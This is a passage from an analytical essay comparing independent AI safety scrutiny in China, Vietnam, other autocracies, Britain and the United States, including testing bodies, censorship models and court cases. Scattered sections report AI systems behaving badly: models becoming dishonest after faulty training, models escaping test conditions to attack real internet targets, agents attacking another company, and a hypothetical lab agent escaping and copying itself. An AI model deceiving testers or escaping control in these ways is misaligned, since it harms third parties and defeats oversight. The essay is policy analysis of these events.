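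Concordia AI also named individual companies' models. The risk scores for cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons rose early and then fell in DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax. The biological risk score of Tencent's Hunyuan rose steeply. On one biology test, 35% of all the models tested refused fewer than one in five harmful requests.

The authorities do not seem to have punished Concordia AI for this. In July 2026 it launched a new version of the platform at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, which Xi Jinping attended for the first time. According to its own list of publications, Concordia AI was still writing about the risks of Chinese open-weight models that autumn.

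The Shanghai AI Laboratory publishes more detailed work. Its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examined 13 named models. Eight were Chinese, from Alibaba, ByteDance, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Zhipu, and five were from American companies. No DeepSeek model was included. The tests covered cyberattacks, persuasion, deception, self-copying and the dangers of self-modifying AI systems.

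In one set of exercises, the models had to break into a server and find a hidden piece of text. They quickly solved the easy and medium tasks but failed those that needed long planning, and they rarely recovered from a mistake. In another experiment, a model became dishonest about unrelated subjects when only 1 to 5% of its training examples were faulty. The laboratory also found that reminding agents to behave safely gave only superficial protection against bad habits they had picked up while working.

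This research is serious but not clearly independent, because the state backs the laboratory, whose director chairs the official working group on AI safety standards. Concordia AI comes closer to independence, though it also works with well-connected institutions such as Tsinghua University.

CAICT is less open about which models failed its tests. In July 2025 it assessed the coding safety of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, and rated two as high-risk and nine as medium-risk. But ChinAI notes that most of CAICT's published results are anonymous. In one, the rate of harmful output from a "domestic" reasoning model rose by 200% under attack, but the model is not named, so users cannot tell which product to avoid.

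The companies' disclosures are somewhat more informative. By January 2026, 22 companies had signed the safety commitments, and 18 had described their practices on a public website, including how they organise their safety teams and test their models. CAICT suggests that future testing could verify these disclosures, so for now readers have to trust the companies.

None of the three organisations' published frontier-risk tests examines police face recognition, software used by courts or welfare offices, or the political censorship built into chatbots. The Shanghai laboratory's work on persuasion comes closest, but it measures whether a model can change opinions, not how a government might use such a model. CAICT and the Chinese company Ant Group did look for political and other sensitive material when they tested DeepSeek-R1, but they treated its presence as the problem. They found that 6%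 of the model's reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories and called this a new content security risk.

### What foreigners can test

Anyone abroad can download an open-weight Chinese model and test it without asking the company or the Chinese government. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, did this with GLM-5.2, which Z.AI released on 16 June 2026. CAISI (2026) finished its assessment on 8 July.

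CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest hacking abilities of any open-weight model at its release, roughly equal to those of an Anthropic model from that February. It was still well behind the best closed American models. CAISI also noted that Z.AI had not reported any results of its own on tests of hacking ability, so the public got this information from a foreign government instead of the developer.

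SaferAI, a non-profit, tested the same model's safeguards and got worse results. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive hacking and dual-use biology. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not complete the hacking test on it.

The foreign results may have influenced Z.AI's decision to release its next model, GLM-5.3, in stages, but there is no evidence that they did.

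Foreign testing has limits. A downloaded model does not come with the filters on the company's own service, so test results may not describe what a user in China sees. Foreigners also cannot read the filed assessment or safely interview employees. They may have their own interests, too. CAISI, for example, belongs to a government competing with China, and its reports compare the two countries' capabilities.

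These tests also put little pressure on the Chinese government. An English-language report about biology safeguards may embarrass Z.AI, but few people in China will read it, and it gives them nothing to organise around. A ruler can therefore tolerate open weights, which bring economic benefits, and still restrict what citizens say about the police. China introduced new export controls on AI in 2026, but Concordia AI did not expect them to end open-weight releases.

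### Suppression, self-censorship or lack of demand?

China could have few independent AI evaluators because the state stops them, because they censor themselves, or because hardly anyone wants their work. Weak demand alone should make scrutiny thin on every subject, whereas state restrictions or self-censorship should leave plenty of published research on harmless subjects and very little on sensitive ones.

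Lack of demand explains a good deal of the shortage in testing for catastrophic risk. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, based on conversations around the Shanghai conference, found that leading Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of compliance, not as a research priority of its own. Regulators mostly ask about content, so companies have little reason to pay for anything else. Several people also told the Asia Society that American restrictions on advanced chips leave Chinese laboratories with less computing power for testing. (Chinese companies have an obvious interest in making that argument, but tests of large models do use a lot of computing power.)

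Demand does not explain well which subjects researchers choose. Chinese researchers have published on viruses, hacking, deception and faulty agents, and have named domestic companies in that work. The gap is in research on the state's own systems and its censorship. Guo Bing's lawsuit shows that some Chinese citizens care about face recognition, so some people would presumably read a good audit of it.

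Self-censorship is a likely reason for this gap, but the evidence is indirect. Researchers know the general limits on political speech, so they do not need a specific warning about AI. Many can also share their views privately. Singer and colleagues describe academics as a main channel for policy ideas in China. A professor with this access may reasonably think that a private memo will achieve more than a public report and will certainly be less risky.

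There are also innocent explanations. Safety testers in other countries concentrate on the same catastrophic risks, and Chinese groups want their results to be comparable. CAICT may keep results anonymous because companies volunteer for its tests and might otherwise decline to take part. Western companies do not always welcome outsiders either. The Future of Life Institute found that the safety frameworks of leading American developers sometimes lacked independent audits.

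There appears to be no documented case in which Chinese authorities punished someone for AI safety research or forced the withdrawal of a safety evaluation. The evidence for active suppression comes from related subjects, where the state has penalised a company over the handling of a software flaw, censors political speech, and controls which associations can exist. Suppression of AI safety work could be hard to detect, because an official can stop a project with a phone call, and a researcher who fears this may never propose one.

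Premise 4 is therefore too broad for China. The state allows organisations in good standing to test companies' models for catastrophic risks and publish unfavourable results. But it has not given anyone a secure right to do this, and nobody seems to have tested whether it would also tolerate such scrutiny of its own systems. A Chinese university could test this by auditing a city's police cameras and publishing the supplier's name and the rate of false matches.

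## When autocrats tolerate outside checks, and what is lost without them

An audit of a city's police cameras would embarrass the city's leaders, but it could be useful to the government in Beijing. If the cameras often misidentify people, the officials who bought them have a strong incentive to keep quiet about it. A ruler who silences everyone outside the state has to rely on those officials to report their own mistakes. Even an autocrat can therefore benefit from independent scrutiny, which is the main challenge to premise 4.

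### Why a ruler might allow critical newspapers

Georgy Egorov, Sergei Guriev and Konstantin Sonin (2009) modelled this problem in *Why Resource-Poor Dictators Allow Freer Media*. A dictator in the model needs officials to work hard but cannot see whether they do. If the media are free, he can learn from the news how well each official has performed, and reward or punish them accordingly. But citizens read the same news and may conclude that the dictator himself is to blame. A dictator with plenty of revenue from natural resources depends less on his officials' work and has more to lose in a revolt, so he censors. One who depends on taxes may tolerate free media.

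One reason censorship might reduce a ruler's revenue, as it did in the earlier invented example, is that officials are badly supervised. Suppose that officials' theft and laziness cost the ruler 8 once nobody can report them. A ruler with revenue of 85 would then expect to keep 77 × 0.96, or 73.9, under censorship, compared with 76.5 with a free press. If he also had 100 from oil, censorship would be the better choice (169.9 against 166.5).

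The earlier finding that dictatorships with more oil tend to have less media freedom supports the model, but it does not show that dictators allow newspapers in order to supervise officials.

China has never had a free press in this sense. In 2007 Freedom House ranked it 181st of 195 countries for press freedom, yet Chinese newspapers were exposing a good deal of official wrongdoing. Even China Central Television, the government's main propaganda channel, had a prime-time programme that investigated corruption. Lorentzen (2014), in *China's Strategic Censorship*, explains this combination with a model in which the ruler allows some critical reporting and then stops it. An earlier draft, Lorentzen's *Deliberately Incomplete Press Censorship* (2009), sets out the steps:

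1. The government sets a punishment for any official whose town appears in a bad news story. It also decides how many such stories it will allow across the country.
2. Each official decides whether to be corrupt. Corruption makes it more likely that the town will do badly, but so do national problems that nobody can observe directly.
3. Reporters write about towns that are doing badly until they reach the limit, when the censors stop them.
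4. The government punishes the officials in the stories.
5. People in struggling towns use the number of stories to estimate how many other towns share their anger, and decide whether to revolt. A revolt is more likely to succeed if more towns join.

Suppose people would revolt if they knew that more than 30% of towns were doing badly, and the censors stop the reporting at 15%. If the true figure is 10%, every story appears and people can see that a revolt would probably fail. If it is 20% or 40%, they see 15% either way, so they know that things are at least that bad but not whether enough others would join a revolt. They stay at home as long as a figure above 30% is unlikely enough. The limit has to be well below 30%, because when the reporting reaches it, people know that the true figure is probably higher.

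At 40%, newspapers cover 15 of every 40 struggling towns, so an official in one of them still has a 37.5% chance of exposure. The limit also hides the other 25 towns from the ruler. Complete press freedom would make officials easier to control but allow a revolt in bad years. A complete ban would leave corruption unchecked. Partial censorship is attractive to a ruler who loses a lot from corruption and would lose even more in a revolution.

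The model works only if reporters stick to local failures. If they could report freely on national politics, readers would not need to count towns. Chinese journalists similarly learned to "swat flies" but not "beat tigers". After the 2008 Sichuan earthquake, for example, the Central Propaganda Department let reporters investigate why so many schools had collapsed, then shut the story down.

Local leaders often prefer no reporting at all. In *China's Media Censorship*, Tai (2014) studied 1,403 secret censorship directives and found that local leaders seeking promotion had more reason than central leaders to hide bad news from their areas. A reporter whom the centre tolerates may therefore still get into trouble with a mayor.

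Lorentzen's examples come from before Xi Jinping took power, and they could also reflect brave journalists finding gaps in the system. Better evidence comes from a field where researchers could run experiments.

### What happened when outsiders watched polluters

For *Non-Governmental Monitoring of Local Governments Increases Compliance with Central Mandates* (2019), Anderson, Buntaine and colleagues worked with a Chinese non-profit, the Institute for Public and Environmental Affairs. National rules require Chinese cities to publish information about pollution, such as which firms have broken the limits. The researchers scored 50 cities from 0 to 100 on how well they did this. A city that followed the rules to the letter would get 60, and the remaining points rewarded information that people could easily use. The researchers published the scores of 25 cities, chosen at random, and kept the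 other 25 private.

| Average score | Before | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities with published scores | 39.9 | 48.8 | 53.4 |
| Cities with unpublished scores | 39.8 | 41.5 | 46.3 |

Publication therefore added about seven points, roughly half of the first group's total improvement. The second-year result is less certain (p = 0.06). The researchers chose cities they expected to respond well, so other cities might improve less. But unrated cities also improved when the researchers published a score for another city in the same province, so the measured effect is too small.

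The rated cities had cleaner air as well as better disclosure. VoxDev's *Increasing government transparency reduced pollution violations and improved air quality in China* (2025) summarises a five-year follow-up that found 37% fewer violations of emission limits in those cities. Fine-particle pollution was 9.6% lower, and regulators carried out 90% more inspections.

The second large trial tested complaints about individual firms. Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues (2024), in *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?*, covered all 24,620 industrial plants whose emissions the Chinese government monitors automatically. For eight months in 2020, the researchers checked each day which plants had broken the limits. Volunteers then complained about some of them in ways that depended on a random draw:

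- For one seventh of the plants, nobody complained.
- For five sevenths, a volunteer complained privately, by contacting the regulator or phoning the firm.
- For one seventh, a volunteer complained publicly on Weibo and tagged the local regulator.

Private complaints reduced violations by about 24%, and public complaints with essentially the same wording reduced them by about 62%. Public complaints also lowered average sulphur dioxide concentrations in emissions by 12.2% and a standard measure of water pollution by 3.7%. The effects of private complaints on these two measures were too small to distinguish from zero. Most large polluters already owned the pollution-control equipment they needed and had sometimes switched it off to save energy.

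The volunteers told the regulators nothing new, since the government's own monitors had recorded every violation. To make some complaints more visible, the researchers paid a marketing company to add about ten likes and shares to half of the Weibo posts. Regulators were then about 40% more likely to reply to these posts and nearly 65% more likely to document an on-site investigation.

Local regulators had told Buntaine and colleagues that politicians wanted them to go easy on important firms, but that protests could end an official's career. The researchers conclude that public complaints made regulators worry more about unrest and less about growth. Private messages threatening to take the matter to a higher level of government had no measurable effect.

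The ratings trial seems to have worked differently. Only eight of the 20 city officials Anderson and colleagues interviewed had heard of the ratings, and there was little sign that the public paid attention. The ratings more likely worked by saving higher levels of government the trouble of checking. Scoring one city took one person about a week.

Anderson and colleagues' own model has room for both explanations. In it, the chance that a local government disobeys the centre is

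*c / (e·δ)*

where *c* is what it costs the centre to check, *δ* is the public discontent that disobedience causes, and *e* measures how much of that damage the centre can undo by stepping in. Outsiders can improve obedience by making checks cheaper or by making disobedience more embarrassing. The ratings appear to have done the first and the Weibo posts the second. An autocrat should find the first much more comfortable.

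UC Santa Barbara's *Public participation in the management of China’s waterways improves their water quality* describes a third trial that supports the same conclusion. Volunteers monitored half of 160 badly polluted rivers in Jiangsu province for 15 months. Pollution fell by about 19% where local and provincial governments received the volunteers' reports at the same time. Posters that gave the results to the public had no detectable effect.

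All three trials used activities that the state already allowed, so they cannot show how it treats other activities. Anderson and colleagues' interviews give some idea. One group planned to send thousands of volunteers to test rural drinking water, but the government cancelled the project. Another reported that a local government had sued to stop its ratings, though the provincial environment bureau encouraged the group to continue.

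Private complaints can be dangerous too. *Spatial Analysis of Citizens’ Environmental Complaints in China* mentions a report that a man in Henan province was beaten in 2021 after he phoned a hotline about a factory.

### Which checks a ruler can afford

These models and trials suggest a narrower version of premise 4, in which an autocrat will tolerate independent scrutiny of companies and local officials if it doesn't build networks, but won't tolerate scrutiny of central agencies. Bad news about a mayor helps the ruler decide whether to replace the mayor, while bad news about a central ministry reflects on the people who run the country. A network is dangerous whatever it criticises, because its members can later turn to another subject.

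The number of stories also matters. One story about a bad hospital is useful to the ruler, but readers who see fifty may conclude that the whole country has the same problem.

For AI, this gives testable predictions. The first matches what Concordia AI and others have been able to publish in China, and the rest are untested.

| Independent scrutiny of AI | Prediction | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A test showing that a company's chatbot gives dangerous advice | Tolerated | Helps the regulator and gives people little to organise around |
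| A report that one city's welfare software rejects valid claims | Tolerated at first, then stopped if other cities have the same fault | Exposes local officials until readers see a national pattern |
| An audit of police face recognition | Usually suppressed | Local police buy the cameras, but the centre relies on them to prevent unrest |
| A study of failures in the CAC's own tests | Suppressed | The blame falls on a central agency |
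| A national association of people harmed by chatbots | Suppressed, even if it criticises only companies | Gives strangers a way to organise |

The second row implies that after a serious AI accident, Chinese newspapers might publish good investigations for several days and then stop, just when readers began to ask whether another could happen elsewhere.

The prediction may not hold for all companies. *Censorship, the Media, and the Market in China* (2020) describes how state-owned enterprises and large private companies press the state to censor bad reports about them. The authorities have also arrested journalists for reporting bad economic news. A small chatbot company probably cannot get the state to censor reports about it, but a company that the government regards as essential to its AI plans might. If it could, it would be closer to a central agency than to an ordinary business.

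AI could also make a ruler less tolerant of outside checks over time. Lorentzen's model implies that newspapers are most useful to a ruler who has no other good way to catch corrupt officials. If AI systems could read every contract and bank transfer, he would need reporters less. Income from AI would also make him less tolerant, much as oil income does in Egorov, Guriev and Sonin's model.

The narrower prediction would be wrong if an autocrat regularly punished people for harmless tests of minor companies, or let them publish damaging audits of his security agencies. This prediction fits the Chinese evidence better than the original premise, which implied that Concordia AI should have been in trouble by now.

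### Four failures, and who would notice

Premise 5 is that serious risks go unchecked without independent scrutiny. No study seems to have compared how well state-controlled and independent checks catch AI failures, so the comparison has to rest on people's motives and on evidence from other fields.

**Someone outside the state misuses a model.** A terrorist asks a chatbot for help with a virus, or a criminal uses an agent to break into a bank. The ruler wants to stop this as much as anyone, and he has strong tools. Companies can check users' identities, keep logs and report suspicious requests to the police. Control-oriented safety should catch much of this misuse, but only if officials look for it, and China's filing tests still leave out biological weapons. Independent testers would still help, because they may think of attacks that officials have missed. Neither independent testing nor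 control-oriented safety can do much about a dangerous model once people have downloaded its weights.

**A company hides bad test results.** Control-oriented safety would probably discover this, since a regulator who can demand documents and run tests has an advantage over a journalist, but it might not correct the problem. Chinese environmental regulators had hourly data from every large polluter, yet more than a third of the plants broke the limits at some point in 2019. The regulators knew and often did nothing until somebody complained in public. An AI regulator could also fail to act if its superiors want domestic companies to beat foreign ones.

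Suppose an experimental AI agent escapes from a government laboratory's computers and the staff shut it down after two days. The ministry that should investigate may also have paid for the project and approved its safety plan. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president acknowledged the military's responsibility only in 1992. Soviet leaders could have found out the truth from their own army, but doctors in the city, and scientists elsewhere who could have learned from the accident, had to work with a false account.

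A rival agency might expose such an accident to the ruler, and a ruler who feared losing control of AI would have good reason to encourage that rivalry. But the exposure would not help other laboratories unless he also told them about the accident. Control-oriented safety seems least likely to handle this failure well, and the narrower version of premise 4 predicts that rulers will also be least tolerant of outsiders here.

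**Officials report only good news.** A province installs AI in its hospitals to meet a national target. The system misses cancers, but each hospital reports success to the city, which passes the report on to the province. Better rules would not help much, because the people who fill in the forms have something to hide. Surprise inspections could work, but they are expensive. A scholar told Anderson and colleagues that higher-level officials had carried out only one large inspection of cities' environmental disclosure in two years.

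Chinese reporters have exposed this kind of failure before. In 2000 the newspaper *Southern Weekend* revealed that unsafe blood collection had infected whole villages in Henan with HIV, often with the help of local officials who profited from the trade. A ruler can allow such reporting at little risk to himself, so AI failures in hospitals may become public even in an autocracy.

A hypothetical example shows why officials' motives matter. Suppose outsiders catch 30% of faults, regardless of which ones officials catch. If officials catch 90% of the faults they want to find, adding outsiders reduces the share that everyone misses from 10% to 7%. If officials catch only 20% of the faults that would embarrass them, adding outsiders reduces the missed share from 80% to 56%, a drop eight times as large.

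Premise 5 is therefore weak for misuse but fairly strong for the state's own failures. This weakens the hope that a few tolerated testers will be enough, because they have the most freedom to work on the problems that officials least need their help with.

### The case for secrecy and speed

An autocrat's defenders could reply that independent scrutiny also has risks. Some findings about AI are dangerous, and a government that controls who sees them can keep them from attackers. On this view, China's vulnerability rules have a reasonable purpose, even if spies also benefit. Redaction avoids most of the problem, but an attacker who learns only that a certain model can help design a weapon still knows which model to try.

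Public attention can also lead regulators to prioritize the wrong problems. In the pollution trial, regulators worked harder on a case because a marketing company had added ten likes and shares to the post, which contained no information about how harmful the pollution was. A chatbot that insults a celebrity would get far more attention than a laboratory model that had learned to deceive its testers. Catastrophic AI risk may also have no victims to complain until it is too late. Experts who confidentially rank risks by likely harm could do better than a crowd. Buntaine and colleagues tested for one version of this problem, in which regulators neglect the firms that nobody complains about, and found no evidence of it.

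A strong regulator may also be able to stop a dangerous system faster. The CAC could order a company to suspend a chatbot the same day, and the company would be unwise to fight the order in court. Avoiding months of litigation would matter a great deal if an agent were copying itself across the internet.

Autocracies are not always this quick. A Chinese environmental regulator that finds a violation must warn the firm, give it a month to improve and inspect it again before imposing a large fine or a shutdown. Regulators also have to know about the danger and want to act on it, and in a state laboratory, the people with the power to shut a system down may be the ones who want the project to continue. That power is most valuable in the first of the four failures, and possibly the second.

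A government can keep secrets and act quickly without banning outside scrutiny. It could keep weapons research confidential, give its regulator emergency powers, and still let journalists report that a hospital's AI misses cancers. The argument for secrecy justifies restricting particular facts, but not barring everyone from asking how well the CAC does its job.

### Repression and the ruler's own AI

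AI may not replace reporters as a ruler's source of honest information. People who fear punishment hide what they think, so the posts and messages a government collects contain little of the dissent it wants its AI to recognise, and the AI learns less from them. In a paper whose abstract is reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?*, Eddie Yang calls this problem the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma".

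Yang tested this with an experiment on AI censorship and data on censorship in China. The AI became less accurate where there had been more censorship and repression. Accuracy fell further during crises, when people said what they really thought, including opinions that were rare in the AI's training data. Adding more data did not easily solve the problem. The free world's existence did help, presumably because people there write openly about subjects that Chinese users avoid.

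The experiment concerned censorship, not safety testing, but the same thing could happen to an AI system that looks for failing hospitals or corrupt officials. If it learns from records that list every hospital as a success, it will see few examples of failure. A ruler could send inspectors to collect better records, but would then have to pay for work that newspapers would otherwise have paid for.

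Some kinds of AI avoid this problem. A camera records a frightened person's face just as well as a contented one's, which may be why face recognition seems to have helped Chinese police despite severe repression. Chatbots are harder to judge. People may tell a chatbot things they would never post publicly, which would give the government better information, at least until they learn that the company has to report them.

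## Whether regime type explains the pattern

Most of the evidence about how autocrats treat AI safety comes from China. But China also has a ruling party built on Lenin's model, an internet regulator that censored websites long before chatbots existed, and a technological rivalry with the United States. Any of these could explain why it favours control-oriented safety. If autocracy is the cause, other autocracies should show the same pattern and democracies should not.

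### Vietnam and its European model

Vietnam is the closest comparison. It is another one-party state, and Bueno de Mesquita and Downs named it among the governments that had learned to ration coordination goods. Its AI law took effect on 1 March 2026, and the government published an English translation, *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (VGP, 2026).

Safety has a broad meaning in this law. A "serious incident" is one that significantly harms, or could harm, people's lives, health, rights or property, the environment, cybersecurity or public order, or that disrupts information systems important to national security. Providers sort their own systems into three risk levels, and high-risk systems need an assessment before launch. The government listed 46 such systems in July 2026, according to Viet Nam News' *Government releases list of 'high-risk' AI systems* (2026). The law also bans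 disabling the controls that let people oversee and stop an AI system. China's nearest equivalents, such as circuit breakers, were still recommendations in December 2026.

Developers, companies and even ordinary users must report incidents to state officials, who can order a company to suspend or recall the system. Auditors have to be independent, but state agencies monitor them periodically. Companies have to give the public only a general description of how a high-risk system works, along with warnings about its risks.

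Vietnam's law gives outsiders some useful information. The authorities must publish the conclusions of their inspections and any penalties. A government agency that uses high-risk AI must assess its impact and publish the assessment, apart from state secrets, business secrets and personal data. A Vietnamese reporter might therefore learn about the faults of a welfare office's software from the office itself. The main Chinese rules on AI services seem to contain no comparable duty. But Vietnam's law does not apply to AI used solely for defence or security, which probably exempts many police systems.

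Vietnam's law even encourages "social organizations" that promote AI safety and ethics, but the country's treatment of environmental groups suggests that this encouragement may be limited. In 2022 courts jailed two of its best-known environmental campaigners, Dang Dinh Bach and Nguy Thi Khanh, for tax evasion.

Most of these rules have foreign precedents. Rajah & Tann Asia's *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026*, a law firm's briefing, traces many of the concepts to the European Union's AI Act. VietnamPlus' *NA passes first-ever Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the state news agency, adds South Korea and Japan as models. Some features of Vietnam's law are therefore poor evidence about autocracy, because the EU also sends reports of serious incidents to officials and exempts AI used only for defence or national security.

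Vietnam's changes to the European text are more revealing:

- The EU's definition of a serious incident does not mention public order, which Vietnam added.
- Vietnam banned falsified content that could seriously harm national security, public order or social safety.
- It banned people from exploiting research, testing or audits of AI systems to break the law.
- The EU's act protects whistleblowers who report violations, but Vietnam's has no such article.

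The ban on exploiting research could worry an honest tester, because Vietnam's criminal code has a vague offence of "abusing democratic freedoms". These changes all favour the state over outsiders, as the coordination-goods account predicts. The duty to publish impact assessments, however, favours outsiders, and it applies to the state's own systems, where an autocrat should be least tolerant of disclosure.

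There has been little time to see which provisions matter in practice. Systems in use before March 2026 have a year to comply, or 18 months in health care, education and finance.

### Two autocracies without a Leninist party

Kazakhstan was part of the Soviet Union but no longer has a Leninist ruling party. It also exports a lot of oil, so Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's model would predict more suppression there than in Vietnam, other things being equal. Its AI law took effect on 18 January 2026, according to PwC's *The President signed the Law “On Artificial Intelligence”* (2025). Khamidullina and Greshnikov (2026), in *Current Issues in Artificial Intelligence Regulation in Kazakhstan*, describe it as the first dedicated AI law in the Eurasian Economic Union, a trade bloc that includes Russia.

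The Republic of Kazakhstan's *Article 11. Safety and security of the Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is only three sentences long. It requires developers to rule out "unforeseen consequences or abuse", a system's output to comply with Kazakh law, and owners to manage the risks. No developer can rule out every unforeseen consequence, so officials could probably find fault with almost any system. The duty to comply with Kazakh law also imposes political limits that the article doesn't list. For example, knowingly spreading false information is a crime in Kazakhstan, and prosecutors have used the offence against journalists and activists.

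Article 11 leaves risk management to the system's owner. It creates no duty to report to the public and gives outsiders no role. A critic who published damaging test results would risk having officials call them false.

The United Arab Emirates has never had a Leninist party. Its 2024 AI charter lists twelve broad principles, including safety, privacy and human oversight, but sets no procedure for reporting incidents. For outsiders, the country's 2021 law on rumours and cybercrime matters more. It sets a minimum of one year in prison for spreading false news online, and two years if the news stirs up public opinion against a state authority. This is close to what the theory predicts, since the same false statement carries a heavier sentence if it might turn people against the state.

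Neither Kazakhstan nor the United Arab Emirates seems to have prosecuted anyone for evaluating an AI system. That may only be because nobody there has published a test that officials objected to.

### Security in London and Washington

Democracies also frame AI safety as security. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said it would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would work with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, to study criminal misuse.

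The United States also dropped "safety" from the name of its institute. In June 2025 the AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which later tested China's GLM-5.2. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained at the time that others had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation.

Nine months later, the same administration invoked national security against an American AI company. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had loosened its terms for military and intelligence customers but still banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) sets out what followed. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief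 executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term. Anthropic refused, and on 3 March Hegseth determined that Claude was a "significant supply chain risk". The department then ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

The government argued that the armed forces could not depend on software whose supplier might stop it from working as they needed. The appeals court in Washington found it reasonable to fear that Anthropic might alter Claude to block functions the department considered necessary and authorised under its contract, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. This is a serious concern for any army. Anthropic feared that the department would use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones. It argued that Congress had written the supply-chain law to deal with hostile states and other bad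 actors, not an American company with open contract terms.

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to challenge the decision in two courts, which disagreed.

| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court, Judge Rita Lin | Federal appeals court, three judges |
| Main issue | Whether the government was punishing Anthropic for its views | Whether a "supply chain risk" requires hostile intent |
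| Ruling | 27 August 2026: for Anthropic on all claims but one | 25 September 2026: for the government, 2–1 |
| Reasoning | The designation was unlawful retaliation | What Anthropic does matters, whatever its motive |

Lin called the designation an "empty invocation of national security", according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by the technology trade association CCIA. Kelley reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026) that Lin also found no meaningful threat from the company's products.

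The supply-chain law covers attempts to "manipulate" a system in order to "deny" its operation. A majority of the Washington judges held that "deny" can mean declining to grant something, so the law can apply to a supplier that openly enforces a restriction. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was aimed at deception and sabotage. She warned that under the majority's reading, any contractor willing to enforce a restriction the department thought unreasonable would count as a risk.

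On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse judged a rehearing likely in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026). He noted that the full court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

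### When a safety rule becomes a threat

Michael Gregory argues that safety rules can become tools of coercion. The dispute supports this argument, although Hegseth used a procurement security law rather than an AI safety rule. If the department had only distrusted Claude, it could have stopped buying it, but the designation also barred contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. A company that knows this can happen may drop a restriction before anyone threatens it. In *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) similarly argues that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits and that this endangers free expression.

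A second American case had a more conventional safety reason. In June 2026 the administration imposed export controls on two newly released Anthropic models, and the company shut off access to them. According to Masnick (2026), a technology commentator, the controls were triggered when Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, told the government about a way to bypass the models' safeguards. R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation* (2026) quotes two policy analysts who called the step an "escalation of government intervention".

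Both cases weaken premise 3 as a claim about autocracy. An elected government also wanted control over AI companies and used security powers to get it. This is consistent with selectorate theory, in which elected leaders have the same motives as autocrats.

Anthropic's case differs more from Chinese experience in how the company could respond. When China's industry ministry suspended its partnership with Alibaba Cloud over the Log4j flaw, the company promised to handle such reports better. Anthropic sued the government, criticised it in public and won in one of two courts. It suffered for resisting, and the Washington ruling may make the next company less willing to try.

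### What outsiders could find out in 2026

Events in the summer of 2026 tested how much outsiders could learn about serious AI failures in Britain and the United States. During several safety tests, models broke out of the test conditions and acted against real targets on the internet. MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, point out that the companies had not yet released these models, so rules about public products would not have prevented the harm. They also cite a news report that AI companies were investigating tens of thousands of incidents.

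The public received detailed accounts of only a few incidents. METR, an independent American organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated one in which OpenAI's agents had attacked another company. In August it published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, which covered how the agents had worked together and what seemed to motivate them. Such an investigation depends on the developer's records, so METR could hardly have done it without OpenAI's help.

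In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the British institute described a failure in one of its own tests. Anthropic, whose model the institute had been testing, published a separate assessment, so readers could compare the two. The equivalent in China would be a CAC report on how one of its own tests went wrong. An institute that investigates itself is not independent, and it chooses what to leave out. But the British institute still published bad news about itself after its name changed in 2025.

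Courts can obtain material that nobody would publish voluntarily. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack on the other company was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported that month. The lawsuit lets the state demand internal documents, some of which may become public at trial. This scrutiny is not strictly independent, because California's attorney general is an official, but he answers to the state's voters and does not need the president's permission to sue.

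State laws such as California's SB 53 modestly increase transparency. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, also covers safety plans and requires developers to report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours.

Companies can obstruct scrutiny without government help. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It accused them of a "breach of trust" and said they had broken its policies on sensitive information. The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which he considered part of his job. The three also feared that the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI replied that the firings "were not about safety concerns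 or speaking out", the Associated Press reported that month.

Outsiders cannot tell from these statements who is right. Companies have legitimate secrets, and safety researchers can mishandle them. But even if OpenAI's account is accurate, its remaining employees may become more cautious about talking to evaluators. SB 53 would not obviously protect them, since METR is neither a public authority nor part of the company.

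The dismissals show that an obstacle to scrutiny is not always a sign of autocracy. In China, too, a company may silence an employee for commercial reasons. But press freedom and free speech, both coordination goods, still allowed the American researchers to put their case to a national news agency and criticise their former employer in a public letter.

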